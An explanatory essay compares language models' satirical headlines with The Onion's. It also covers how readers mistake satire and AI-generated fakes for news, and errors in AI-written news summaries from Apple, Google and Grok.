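The best-known comparison of a chatbot with professional satirists is *How funny is ChatGPT?* (Gorenz and Schwarz, 2024). It tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. The researchers gave the model the 50 most recent headlines from The Onion's "Local" section and asked for 20 new ones in the same style. They also randomly selected 20 of the 50 Onion headlines. Each of 217 psychology students at the University of Southern California rated five headlines from each set, without knowing who had written them, on a scale from 0 ("not funny at all") to 6 ("very funny").

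The Onion's headlines received an average rating of 2.49 and ChatGPT's 2.37, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14). ChatGPT wrote two of the four highest-rated headlines, including the top one, "Local Man Discovers New Emotion, Still Can't Describe It Properly". Gorenz and Schwarz searched for ChatGPT's headlines online and found no sign that it had copied them. They concluded that the quality was comparable and that language models could threaten comedy writers' jobs.

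Despite that conclusion, the study could easily have missed a small real advantage for The Onion. By average rating, 48.8% of the students preferred The Onion, 36.9% preferred ChatGPT and 14.3% had no preference. If the two sources were equally good, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about one time in 15. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.19 standard deviations or more, and the observed difference works out at about 0.10. Neither set did particularly well, since both averages are below the middle of the scale.

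The set-up may also have helped ChatGPT. The 20 Onion headlines in the test were among the 50 it had been given as examples. Gorenz and Schwarz chose local items because GPT-3.5 had no access to recent news, so the test left out political satire, where a writer has to know the news and choose a target. The students were about 20 years old, and only 22 of them followed The Onion. On the other hand, the researchers used all 20 headlines from ChatGPT's one reply instead of picking the best, though 20 headlines are a small sample of what a model can do.

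The British comedy website Chortle's report on the study, *ChatGPT 'writes funnier jokes than humans'*, prints ten of the headlines as a quiz. One of The Onion's reads "Hiker climbs up ridge to get better view of where body will be found". It reads like an ordinary hiking story until the last words, which reveal that the hiker is about to die. ChatGPT's "Man attempts to break world record for longest staring contest with refrigerator" is odd throughout, but the reader doesn't have to work anything out to get the joke. The Onion's examples are also much darker, including an impatient murderer and parents explaining to their adopted child why he is so ugly, while ChatGPT's four are all gentle. A mean funniness rating doesn't capture this difference, which would matter to a newspaper that wants to ridicule somebody.

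Horvitz, Chen and colleagues had found a much wider gap, with raters finding 24% of Onion headlines funny against 8% of those by the same GPT-3.5. Their models had to turn a given serious headline into satire, whereas ChatGPT in the other study could invent any small-town event, which is probably easier. In a separate experiment, Gorenz and Schwarz compared ChatGPT with 105 online workers on jokes other than headlines, and it outperformed 63% to 87% of them, depending on the task. The models of 2023 were therefore funnier than most people who try to write a joke on request, but whether they were as funny as professionals depended on the test. Those models are now several generations old.

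### Tests of newer models

Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test, a contest for joke-writing programs called *SemEval-2026 Task 1*. To stop the programs from reciting old jokes, the organizers asked for jokes that were about recent news headlines or contained two words that rarely occur together. The jokes were in English, Spanish and Chinese, and 37 teams entered. According to the contest's website, MWAHAHA, anyone on the internet could judge. Voters compared jokes in pairs, and their choices determined each system's rating, much as match results determine a chess player's.

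The organizers' own entry, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, tied for first place in every part of the contest. Most of the more elaborate systems that scored higher were ahead by less than the margin of error, which shows that elaborate engineering added little to a good model. The contest compared programs only with one another, so its results can't show how close any of them came to a professional.

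Many of the entries tried to reproduce how comedy writers work. *Aba_team at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes a system that plans a joke before writing it, with separate policies for puns, satire and irony. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) focuses on choosing between jokes, using software trained partly on Reddit votes to predict people's preferences. The team treated these votes as a rough guide, since a joke's score also depends on how many people saw it.

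The instructions in *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) ban hate, stereotypes and mockery of victims. They also tell the model to "avoid targeting people or groups" and to prefer jokes about itself or harmless objects. Satire needs a target, so a model that followed these instructions strictly could write jokes about the news but very little satire.

*Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025) used software to look for stereotypes in the satire that models had written for the study by Horvitz, Chen and colleagues. The software found them in 14% of GPT-4's satirical headlines, against 9% of the serious headlines they were based on. For GPT-3.5, the figure rose from 9% to 18%. The satire that people had found funny contained more stereotypes than the rest. The same software labelled more than 80% of the serious headlines toxic, which suggests that it flags too many headlines, so the increases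 are better evidence than the rates themselves.

Progress is hard to measure because people disagree about what is funny. For *HumorGen* (2026), three people chose the better of two jokes in 60 pairs. All three agreed on 31.7% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Researchers who want thousands of ratings often use another language model as the judge, but in the same test the model's choice matched the human consensus in 58.3% of pairs, compared with about half for a coin toss.

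Language models used as judges also tend to overrate humor written by models. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) studied Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players give funny answers to a prompt. People rated the models' answers below the average human answer, but model judges rated the same answers as good as or better than the best human ones. Any claim that a new model is funnier therefore needs support from human raters.

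Miller, Amir and colleagues (2026) collected several relevant studies in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum 2026)*. Agrawal and Mamidi compared jokes from five sizes of the Qwen3 model, from 8 billion to 235 billion parameters. A model judge ranked them in exact order of size, but people saw no significant difference overall. People did prefer the largest model when only the themes on which raters agreed were counted. Lemmens, Genette and colleagues found no significant difference between people's ratings of celebrity roasts by GPT-4o and by humans, and the raters had trouble telling who had written which. Roasts are closer to satire than whimsical local news is, because each roast has a named target. As with ChatGPT's headlines, though, finding no significant difference does not prove that the human and machine-written roasts are equally funny.

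### What professional satirists say

The Onion's staff reject the idea. News Machines' *Taking a hard line against AI* reports that Ben Collins, the paper's chief executive, told a journalism conference in September 2025 that AI was "not funny at all". He argued that a model picks the middle of everything on the internet, and that "jokes are never the middle of anything". Horvitz, Chen and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the poor jokes of 2023. But what counts as the middle depends on the request, because instructions and examples change which words are probable. In support of Collins, News Machines cites a 2023 study in which ChatGPT, asked for a joke 1,008 times, gave the same 25 jokes more than 90% of the time. Gorenz and Schwarz had already pointed out that the request in that study included no topic, examples or context.

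Collins also has a commercial interest in the question. The Onion had 56,000 subscribers by then, and he presents human authorship as part of what they pay for.

Chad Nackers, The Onion's editor-in-chief, made a more moderate case in a Reuters interview published by the Taipei Times (2025). He is "100 percent against AI" and said The Onion doesn't use it at all. He thinks a model analyses jokes without grasping their nuances, and cited Google's AI repeating as advice an Onion article in which geologists recommend eating rocks. That error shows a failure to recognise satire, which is a separate skill from writing it. Nackers conceded that someone who knew what they were doing could probably edit a model's output into something that worked. His main objection, which better jokes would not answer, was that satire consists of "humans making things for other humans".

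Other professionals are less hostile. Rich expects film studios to use models for the kind of screenplays whose authors nobody knows by name, and is now less inclined to write them himself. Mankoff has kept working with computer scientists since Botnik. The Daily Cartoonist's *Can AI Be Taught Gag Writing?* (2026) reports that he collaborated with a team that includes researchers at Koç University in Turkey on a new method for teaching models how humour works.

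## Can readers tell satire, false reports and real news apart?

Google's AI mistook an Onion article for fact, and people make the same mistake so often that a large online community exists to ridicule them. Viewers also misread television satire. Stephen Colbert used to play a conservative pundit on his comedy show, and researchers found that conservative viewers regularly took the character's opinions for Colbert's own.

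### Who believed the jokes

R. Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen, communication researchers at Ohio State University, tried to measure how common such mistakes are in American politics. Every two weeks for six months in 2019, they looked for the ten most shared false political stories on social media, including both satire and deliberate fakes. They turned the stories into short claims and asked a representative group of more than 800 Americans whether each claim was true or false and how sure they were.

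*Maybe you know that article is satire* (Nieman Lab, 2019) covers 120 claims, of which 23 came from The Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical site, and nine from The Onion. It counts people as believing a claim only if they called it "definitely true". By that measure, at least 15% of Republicans believed each of eight Bee claims. One of the most widely believed rested on invented quotes from Ilhan Omar, a Democratic congresswoman. Another was that Senator Bernie Sanders had criticised the billionaire who paid off the student debts of Morehouse College's graduates. Some Democrats also believed the Bee's claims, but considerably fewer.

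The Onion fooled Democrats more than Republicans, but it fooled Democrats less than the Bee fooled Republicans. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, then an adviser to President Trump, had questioned the value of the rule of law. Members of both parties tended to believe jokes that made the other side look bad. However, most people were not certain that any given joke was true. For 15 of the Bee's claims, fewer than 15% were certain, even among Republicans.

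The researchers were replying in part to David French, a conservative columnist who had criticised Snopes for fact-checking a Babylon Bee story that he considered "obvious satire". They agreed that some satire is easy to spot, such as the Bee's report that Trump had put Joe Biden in charge of airport security because of his skill at unwanted touching. But they argued that to recognise satire, a reader has to know the issue, know how politicians normally talk about it and notice the exaggeration, while the site copies the look and tone of news. Their example was an Onion story in which John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, called an attack on two Saudi oil tankers "an attack on all Americans", which he might well have said. French accepted that Snopes could usefully remind readers that satire is satire, and the researchers had found in another experiment that a satire label made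 people less likely to believe a story.

An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner (2019) made the more damaging objection that people in the survey never saw the Bee's headlines, only the researchers' paraphrases, which often left out the joke.

| Babylon Bee headline | Claim in the survey, shortened |
|---|---|
| "Nation Awaits Apology From Media That Pushed Fake News Story For Two Years" | Most Americans think major media companies should apologise for the story of collusion between Trump and Russia |
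| A made-up quote in which Ilhan Omar asks why, if Israel is innocent, its people "Insist On Being Jews" | Omar said that being Jewish is an inherently hostile act |
| CNN: "God Allowed The Mueller Report To Test Our Unshakable Faith In Collusion" | The CNN anchor Anderson Cooper said no evidence would change his belief in collusion |

The first claim is about public opinion, and a Republican could believe it without having seen the joke. The third replaces a parody of religious faith with stubbornness, a trait many viewers would expect of a television anchor. The survey therefore measures how many people accepted a claim that a popular joke had also made, not how many read a Bee headline and took it for news. To separate the two, the researchers could have added similar claims that no site had joked about and compared the rates of belief.

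The Examiner went too far in saying that the paraphrases had predetermined the result, since people could reject the claims and mostly did. Paraphrases also resemble what many people see online, because users often repeat a joke in their own words. West and Horvitz's online game is better evidence about the original wording. Its players mistook 8% of real Onion headlines for serious news. They knew they were sorting satire from news, so people who came across the same headlines without warning might make more mistakes.

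### How a joke loses its source

In February 2025, the satirical Facebook page America's Last Line of Defense posted that DOGE, the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, had stopped a payment of $2.6 million a year to Barack Obama for the use of his name in "Obamacare". The joke reached the president of the United States nearly nine months later. The page belongs to Christopher Blair, a liberal from Maine who writes made-up news to fool conservatives. According to *Claim DOGE Halted $2.6 Million Annual Payment To Obama For 'Obamacare Royalties'* (2025), a report by the fact-checking website Lead Stories, the picture in the post carried the notice "Nothing on the page is real". The first comment linked to an article on Blair's site, the Dunning-Kruger Times, whose "About Us" page describes everything there as fiction.

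*Is Obama getting royalties from Obamacare?* (Tuquero, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, traced how the claim then spread. In March, accounts on X posted it as breaking news, with the sum now at $2.5 million. On November 9, Trump shared a screenshot with the same words on his own network, Truth Social, and added "WOW!" Blair's page celebrated that the president had reposted one of its most popular stories ever. The White House did not say whether Trump knew the story was satire.

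The notice, the link, the name of the page and the date had all disappeared along the way. Without the date, a story from February looked new in November. Screenshots make such losses likely because they have no link and anyone can crop them. In February 2026, Blair's page posted that investigators had found Bernie Sanders's secret companies and bank accounts in China. Schenk (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Joke Meme About Owning Companies And Bank Accounts In China*, found a viral copy on X with the corner containing the disclaimer cropped out. People who see only the picture also miss the hints Blair hides in his articles, such as characters called Art Tubolls, an anagram of his nickname, Busta Troll.

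Readers can mistake satire for news even when the post has not been cropped. In 2025 the Midland Gazette, a satirical Facebook page in Michigan, announced that Saginaw Bay would be renamed "Bay Bay". Michigan Public's *What a fake post about Saginaw Bay can teach us* (2025) reports that many Facebook users could not tell that it was satire, and that a Fox News crew drove up from Detroit to interview the writer, Ben Tierney. He had expected the post to get little attention. It may have fooled people because a real local government might approve a silly new name for a bay.

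Machine-made material adds to this problem. In June 2026 the Instagram account The Dude Humor Report posted that police in Boston had arrested a man named Ethan Caldwell for posing as a museum guide and inventing the history of every painting. The post reads like an ordinary crime report, with details such as the lanyard he bought online and the number of weekends he worked, and included a mugshot. Tereszcuk (2026), in *FAKE Story About Ethan Caldwell Arrested*, ran the mugshot through a detection tool, which rated it 99.9% likely to be AI-generated. She did not test the text. The account called itself satire in its profile and in the caption, but other users reposted the story without its logo or any mention that it was a joke.

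In *The Misinfo Election*, written as Britain headed towards a general election, the writer Tom Phillips observed that a lot of misinformation is just humour without its context, such as satire that people mistake for reality or a private joke that gets out of a group chat. He thought AI would make all of it easier to produce. The Caldwell mugshot fits that prediction, because in the past a joker would have needed a photograph of a real person.

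### "Satire" as a disclaimer

Blair says he is a comedian and compares himself to Sacha Baron Cohen, who tricks conservatives on camera to ridicule them. His page also describes itself as a network of "trollery and propaganda for cash". He labels his pictures, but The Star's *Fake news still has a home on Facebook* (2024) notes that his headlines are often indistinguishable from the other falsehoods on the site. Facebook allows satirical pages with or without a label, and "satire" has become a popular defence for people who run fake news pages, though they typically mention it only in an obscure part of the page, if at all.

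Hoaxers have a practical reason to call their stories satire. Lead Stories' *Satire Policy* explains that readers learn from either label, "false" or "satire", that a story isn't real, but the difference matters greatly to companies such as Google and Facebook. A hoaxer who gets a false story treated as satire may therefore avoid the consequences of publishing a falsehood.

Stephen Harrington, who studies satire at the Queensland University of Technology, told AAP FactCheck, an Australian fact-checking service, that satire should have a clear target and that its audience should easily recognise it. The articles he was commenting on met neither standard. Some came from a network that runs the websites SpaceXMania and Esspots. Its operator, Muhammad Shabayer Shaukat, a 28-year-old in Pakistan, defended his work but said it was ultimately about money.

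In September 2023 SpaceXMania, a site that labelled its articles as satire, published a story claiming that Musk had posted "Hunter is going down", which many readers would take as a reference to President Biden's son. Snopes found no record of any such post, and a scan suggested that at least part of the story was written with AI tools. The story has no visible joke. It reports the invented post and speculates about what it might mean, as real celebrity news often does.

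Other sites have used a model to remove the satire. Lead Stories (2023) found a copy of one of Blair's stories that seemed to have gone through ChatGPT. A detection tool put the chance that software had written the text at 99.9% for the copy and 0% for Blair's original. Sites that copied his work had long left out the disclaimer and the hints that it was satire. When a model also rewrites the article, a search for the original's wording may no longer find the copy.

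By 2026, the people behind such stories did not always need to copy satirists. Duke (2026), in *Posts Saying Your Favorite Celeb Went Live At 3 A.M*, describes a series of AI-generated Facebook posts that he traced to a spam operation managed from Vietnam. In each one, a celebrity starts a live video at three in the morning and reads out a threatening message sent to silence them. Duke lists more than 50 versions, featuring P!nk, Stephen King, Mark Carney and Pope Leo XIV, among others. He mentions no satire label on any of them. Anybody who read several of these posts in a row would notice the template, but a fan of one celebrity may see only the version about that celebrity.

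### Do people believe machine-written news?

Researchers have tested this mostly with articles and posts, rarely with headlines alone, and their results depend a good deal on what they asked people to do.

*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, by Sarah Kreps, Miles McCain and Miles Brundage, published in a journal in 2022, describes the Cornell experiments that OpenAI considered when it released GPT-2. People read the text of news stories and rated how credible they were. They were largely unable to tell GPT-2's text from a journalist's, and their political party affected which stories they found credible. However, reading GPT-2's stories did little to change their views on policy.

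In 2023, Giovanni Spitale and his colleagues tested 697 people with material closer in length to a headline: tweets about subjects such as vaccines and climate change. Some tweets came from Twitter users and others from GPT-3, and participants had to decide whether each was accurate and whether a person or a machine had written it. They could not tell who had written the tweets. They recognised 84% of GPT-3's accurate tweets as accurate, compared with 72% of those by people, according to Fast Company Middle East. They were slightly worse at spotting GPT-3's false tweets, identifying 89% of them and 92% of those by people. Spitale suspected that GPT-3's regular sentence structure made its tweets easier to follow. People also judged its false tweets faster.

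Those high scores are probably due partly to the topics. Someone who knows that vaccines don't cause autism can reject a tweet saying that they do, however well it is written. Readers have much less knowledge to check invented news against, and they did far worse in a test that used it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?*, held a contest at Penn State University in which 110 students and staff used chatbots to write 252 fake news stories, with prizes of up to $500. Another 84 people then each read 18 full stories, nine fake and nine real, and marked each as fake or real. They knew that some were fake and could not look anything up, and the four best judges won $50 each.

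People caught about 60% of the fakes, where guessing would catch 50%. This may overstate their skill, because someone who called 60% of all stories fake without reading them would also catch 60% of the fakes, so how people judged the real stories matters just as much. GPT-4o, which judged the same material, recognised 68% more of the real stories than people did. It can't have recognised more than 100% of them, so people recognised at most 100 ÷ 1.68, or about 60%. Since people believed about 40% of the fakes, their discernment, the gap between belief in true news and belief in false news, was at most about 20 percentage points.

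Wang and colleagues think that the warning made people suspicious of everything, including real news. They had also chosen unusual real stories so that nobody would already know them, and strange true stories are harder to believe than ordinary ones. GPT-4o also caught only about 60% of the fakes. It may have done better than the human judges on the real stories because its training data included news they had never read.

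The judges did worst with stories that the writer had revised by hand, for example by changing odd names or unrealistic places. Three people read each story, and at least two of them spotted the fake in only 38% of these cases, compared with about two-thirds for most other methods. The percentages are based on only 13 stories, so the difference could be partly chance. But professional writers of false news can make the same edits in a minute or two. Pictures made little difference overall. The judges caught 75% of fakes with AI-generated pictures and 65% of those with genuine photographs, though there were only 12 AI-generated pictures. Chatbots and image generators have improved a great deal since the contest in spring 2024, so clumsy wording and odd pictures probably help readers less now.

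The closest test using only headlines is the humour study by Horvitz, Chen and colleagues, in which students believed 81% of genuine headlines and 49% of Onion jokes edited by GPT-4. The 32-point gap is wider than the one at Penn State, but the students were also looking for satire, and traces of the original jokes may have helped them spot some of the edited headlines.

None of these studies settles whether readers find machine-written falsehoods more believable than human ones. Research led by Silje Susanne Alvestad, a linguist in Norway, suggests they do. Jære, in *Artificial intelligence makes fake news more credible*, reports that her team showed Americans excerpts of disinformation without saying whether a person or a machine had written them. Readers rated the AI-generated excerpts as more credible and more informative, and significantly more of them wanted to continue reading those.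 The AI-generated excerpts did not score highly for emotional appeal, which surprised Alvestad. Jære gives neither the number of readers nor the size of the differences, so the result shows little more than the direction of the effect.

Alvestad's earlier work on false news written by people offers a possible explanation. Her team found that human writers of false news often sound too certain and use many words like "obviously". In the articles of a New York Times reporter who had invented stories, the false ones were also more conversational than the true ones. A language model has learned the style of sober reporting and can write anything in that style. The machine-written propaganda her team studied tends to cite unnamed authorities, as in "according to researchers", which sounds like journalism but gives the reader nothing to check.

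Another experiment found no advantage for AI-written articles. PsyPost, a site that covers psychology research, describes a study of a Russian propaganda site that had started using AI. Researchers randomly assigned 880 American adults to read the site's articles about the invasion of Ukraine from before or after the change. Both groups agreed with the articles to about the same degree and found the site equally credible. Each person read whole articles from only one period, so nobody could compare the two styles directly. Alvestad's readers, by contrast, chose which excerpt they would continue reading, which encourages comparison and may make small differences in polish seem larger. People on social media rarely see two versions of the same false story side by side, so the propaganda study is closer to their situation. Equal credibility is good enough for propagandists because AI-written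 articles cost much less to produce.

### Why judging a headline in a survey differs from scrolling past it

Surveys make people answer questions on which many would otherwise have no opinion, such as whether Conway questioned the rule of law. Some of those who say "true" are guessing, or want to say something unflattering about the other party. Garrett, Bond and Poulsen required a confident answer, which removes many of the guesses but can't remove party loyalty. On a social feed, somebody may scroll past the same claim without deciding whether it is true, and remember it a month later without remembering that it was a joke.

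Asking people to find fakes also changes what they notice. They look for odd names and missing sources, which people casually reading on their phones usually don't do. This suggests that the tests overstate how well people would spot fakes in everyday reading. The tests also understate how often people believe real news, because people who are expecting fakes reject true stories that they would normally accept.

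The proportion of fakes also matters. Half of the stories in the Penn State test were fake, a higher share than in most people's feeds. If a reader with the best discernment consistent with the Penn State results saw 1,000 news posts, 50 of them fake, they would call 60% of the fakes and 40% of the real posts fake. They would therefore reject 30 fakes and 380 real stories, so only 7% of the rejected posts would be fake, compared with 60% in the test. A skill that seems modest but useful in the laboratory could do more harm than good if people applied it to every post they saw. In practice they don't, so they avoid rejecting real news but remain vulnerable to the fakes.

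Studying real feeds avoids some of these problems but makes it hard to know what people believed. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, recorded more than 380,000 reactions to just over 100 Facebook posts, most of which paired invented stories about British politics with fake AI pictures. The pages had names like "Britain Awakens", and the profiles that managed them appeared to be in Vietnam. The reactions don't show whether people believed the stories, and some may have come from fake accounts. In Michigan, people argued about whether "Bay Bay" towels were real merchandise while a bar sold a "Bay Bay" drink to customers who presumably knew the joke. A count of comments and shares would not distinguish people who took the joke seriously from those who didn't.

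False posts occasionally fool people whose job is to check facts. In January 2026, an anonymous writer on Reddit accused an unnamed food delivery company of mistreating its workers. Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, reports that hundreds of thousands of users engaged with the post, which was apparently AI-generated, and that some news outlets gave the allegations credibility. The accusation was plausible, and nobody had warned readers to expect a fake. Several journalists exposed it by showing that further evidence the writer supplied was AI-generated.

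## What goes wrong when phones, platforms and newsrooms let a model write headlines?

A model can also turn an accurate story into a false headline. On 21 November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister. The New York Times reported this, but Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on newer Apple devices, merged three of the newspaper's alerts into one line on an iPhone and summarised this one as "Netanyahu arrested". BBC News described the case in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, but could not verify the screenshot, which a journalist at the news site ProPublica had posted. Several similar errors soon followed.

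### How shortening makes a true story false

If the alert had read "Court issues arrest warrant for Netanyahu", the event it described would have been a court issuing a warrant. "Arrest" only describes the kind of warrant, and the arrest itself may never take place. A summary that keeps only the two most striking words, "arrest" and "Netanyahu", leaves out that a court issued a warrant. The two words need a verb to make a headline, so "arrest" becomes "arrested", and a court's permission to make an arrest becomes a report that it has been made.

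Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because "Netanyahu arrest warrant" is accurate and only one word longer than "Netanyahu arrested". Familiar wording probably contributed, since language models favour words that often occur together, and a name followed by "arrested" is among the most common patterns in news. This is an inference from the two lines, because nobody outside Apple can see how the model got from one to the other.

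After the Golden Globes in January 2025, a headline said that the comedian Nikki Glaser had "killed as host" of the ceremony. According to AppleInsider, Apple's software misinterpreted this as a report that she had been killed there. Among comedians, to kill is to make an audience laugh hard, and the words "as host" show that the headline meant this by naming the job she did well. But headlines also leave out the word "was", so without "as host", "Nikki Glaser killed" can equally mean that somebody killed her, which is what "killed" nearly always means in the news.

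An automatic check might not catch this error. "Nikki Glaser killed" consists of words from the original headline, in their original order, so software that looked only for invented words would pass it. To catch the error, the software would have to interpret the headline correctly, which the model that wrote the summary failed to do.

A summary can mislead by dropping only part of a word. Pixel Envy's *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline* describes a summary on the blogger's own phone that mentioned a "vaccine lawyer" helping to pick health officials. The man was an anti-vaccine lawyer, but readers of the summary would probably think he supported vaccines.

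When software merges stories, it can also attach a fact from one to a name from another. AppleInsider lists "Brazilian tennis player Rafael Nadal comes out as gay", which confused the Spanish champion with João Lucas Reis da Silva, a Brazilian player. The more alerts a notification combines, the more likely it is to contain an error. If software shortened each alert correctly 98% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, about 6% of notifications that combined three alerts would contain at least one mistake. The accurate items around the false one would make it look more reliable.

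### Apple's notification summaries

The BBC complained to Apple in December 2024, the week Apple Intelligence launched in Britain, about a notification the software had written under the BBC's name. It began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York, had not shot himself. The rest of the notification, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate.

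It's harder to say which word was dropped in this case. The coverage linked a suspect, a shooting and a victim. If the summary lost the victim, only Mangione and the shooting were left, and because "shoots" needs an object, the model may have filled the gap with "himself". This is a guess, but it fits the pattern of the other cases.

In *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, Willison (2024) understood that a small model with three billion parameters wrote these summaries on the phone itself. He concluded that nobody should have a language model summarize headlines without human review. Such review would be difficult with Apple's design because each phone combines whichever alerts its owner has received. Two BBC readers may therefore see different summaries, and no editor at the BBC or Apple sees them first. The BBC also can't easily issue a correction, because it doesn't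 know who received the false version.

Apple first responded, in January 2025, by promising a clearer label. Until then, the only sign that software had written a summary had been a small icon of an arrow and lines of text. heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* called the promised update a rather mild remedy, and noted that Apple also said the summaries were optional and users could report bad ones. With a clearer label, readers would know that Apple's software wrote the line about Mangione, but they would still have to open the BBC's app to learn that the line was false.

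More errors followed, including a notification, sent the day before the final, that a darts player had won the world championship. After another error, in a summary of Washington Post alerts, Apple suspended the feature for news. BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that test versions of iOS 18.3, the iPhone's operating system, switched off summaries for all news and entertainment apps and put those for other apps in italics. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, said the feature should stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. Newspapers with human editors don't meet that standard. A fairer test would be whether the summaries are wrong more often than editors' headlines, but Apple had not disclosed even the number of complaints it had received.

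The summaries came back in 2025, first in a test version of iOS 26 and then for everyone in September. Users who switch them on for news apps see a warning in red text: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." The warning is accurate, but following it means opening each story to check its summary, which is the work the feature is meant to save.

There is some evidence that Apple's news summaries improved when they returned in iOS 26. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*, written a month after the release, notes that they now also carry the footer "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". Its author had seen about one wrong summary a week under iOS 18, across all his apps, but could not remember any since news summaries returned. At the old rate he would have expected about four in a month, and the chance of seeing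 none would have been about 2%. So the rate on his phone probably fell, unless he had stopped looking as carefully. He also found no reports of new scandals, but that is weaker evidence, since a false alert was a story in December 2024 partly because the feature was new, and reporters may have lost interest.

Apple has said little about what it changed. Many of the iPhone's latest features run on a newer generation of Apple's AI, according to *Apple Intelligence has 20+ brand new features in iOS 27* (Christoffel, 2026), so the good results from one month in autumn 2025 came from an older system. A better model should make fewer mistakes like "Netanyahu arrested", but rarer mistakes may be harder to notice.

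### Google's rewritten headlines

Google had the same problem in Discover, its personalised feed of stories on smartphones. Late in 2025 it began testing AI-written headlines there, many of them about four words long. The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* shows two of them beside the originals.

| Original headline, partly paraphrased | Google's version |
|---|---|
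| The Steam Machine resembles a console, "but don't expect it to be priced like one" | "Steam Machine price revealed" |
| One AMD graphics chip "Outsells The Entire NVIDIA RTX 50 Series" at a well-known German shop | "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" |

The Steam Machine is a gaming computer from Valve, and the story, by the technology site Ars Technica, gave no price. Google's version still mentioned the price but dropped "don't expect", the words that showed the article was a prediction. The second headline presented one chip outselling a rival's range at one German shop as a general victory for AMD. A reader could easily take "tops" to mean that the chip was faster, rather than that it sold better.

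Anyone who tapped the first headline to learn the price would have been disappointed, and would probably have blamed Ars Technica. The Decoder pointed out that Google's Discover rules tell publishers to avoid clickbait. Google replied that this was a small test, meant to help people understand articles more quickly.

Google had made the feature permanent by January 2026. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) reports that the company defended it as good for "user satisfaction". Google also said it was not replacing any publisher's headline, but writing a title for a "trending topic", a group of reports by several outlets on the same subject.

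The second part is correct as far as it goes, and the design contains some clues. A trending topic shows up to three outlets' icons and a label such as "Android Authority +11", and it has no button for following a single outlet. Otherwise the card looks like an ordinary news item, with a picture from the first outlet named that opens that outlet's story when tapped. Most readers scrolling through a feed will not notice that the Follow button is missing.

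User satisfaction is a poor defence of machine-written headlines because readers can be satisfied with a false one. Someone who glances at "Steam Machine price revealed" and scrolls on has no reason to be dissatisfied. CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) found another example in Discover, where the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" was attached to an article in the computer magazine PCMag that had reported the opposite. Only people who opened the article could discover the mistake, while everyone else was left thinking they knew the news.

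In March 2026 the technology site The Verge found that Google was also rewriting headlines in its ordinary search results. One of The Verge's headlines joked that Microsoft's new branding for Copilot, its AI assistant, was typical of the company. Google replaced it with "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". The new headline is not false, but it leaves out Microsoft, the target of the joke, and is duller than the one The Verge's editors chose. Google told CJR that it had used a language model to make a title from text on the page, as part of a small experiment in matching titles to searches. It said that it had no plans to introduce the feature generally but would run similar experiments in future, and that automated systems had generated titles in Search for many years.

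In June, Google went further in Discover and sporadically began replacing links to stories with a short AI summary followed by the logos of the publishers it drew on (Tobitt, 2026, *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic*). Nicola Agius, who is responsible for search and Discover at the British newspaper group Reach, found one that covered 14 publishers' stories about Jennifer Lopez appearing at an Ariana Grande concert. She could open only People magazine's story, although the outlets had taken different angles and she would have liked to read more than one. Publishers lose traffic as a result, and readers find it harder to trace a mistake. If a summary of 14 stories contains a false sentence, the reader can't tell which outlet it came from, or whether any of them published it.

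Publishers' main complaint about all these features is that a mistake by Apple or Google appears beside the publisher's name. Jessie Willms, who co-founded a newsletter on search for journalists, told CJR that people already had many reasons not to trust news organisations. In a BBC survey cited in the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. People don't always predict their own reactions well, and they would first have to notice the error. Still, the result suggests that a label naming the software would not fully protect the outlet, because many people would blame the outlet as well as the software.

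### Jokes reported as news

Apple and Google were shortening journalists' work, whereas in 2024 the social network X had its chatbot Grok write headlines for trending topics from users' posts. That April, the basketball player Klay Thompson missed all ten of his shots in a game in Sacramento, and fans joked that he had been throwing bricks, slang for bad misses. Grok wrote a headline claiming that Thompson had been accused of a brick-vandalism spree. The same month, Grok also wrote a headline about an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv that had not happened.

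The Thompson headline repeats the Nikki Glaser mistake of taking slang literally. But Apple's software had a correct headline to work from, whereas Grok had only many posts making the same joke about bricks in Sacramento. It may have treated them as separate eyewitness accounts.

Search engines can make a similar mistake with a single page. In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, told users that geologists recommend eating one rock a day. The advice came from an Onion article, which the paper's editor later cited as proof that AI doesn't understand jokes. Another answer suggested using non-toxic glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google called these "isolated examples". The rock answer probably appeared because serious publications have little reason to discuss how many rocks a person should eat, so a search for the answer is likely to turn up satire. A summary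 then leaves out the paper's name, which would have given the joke away.

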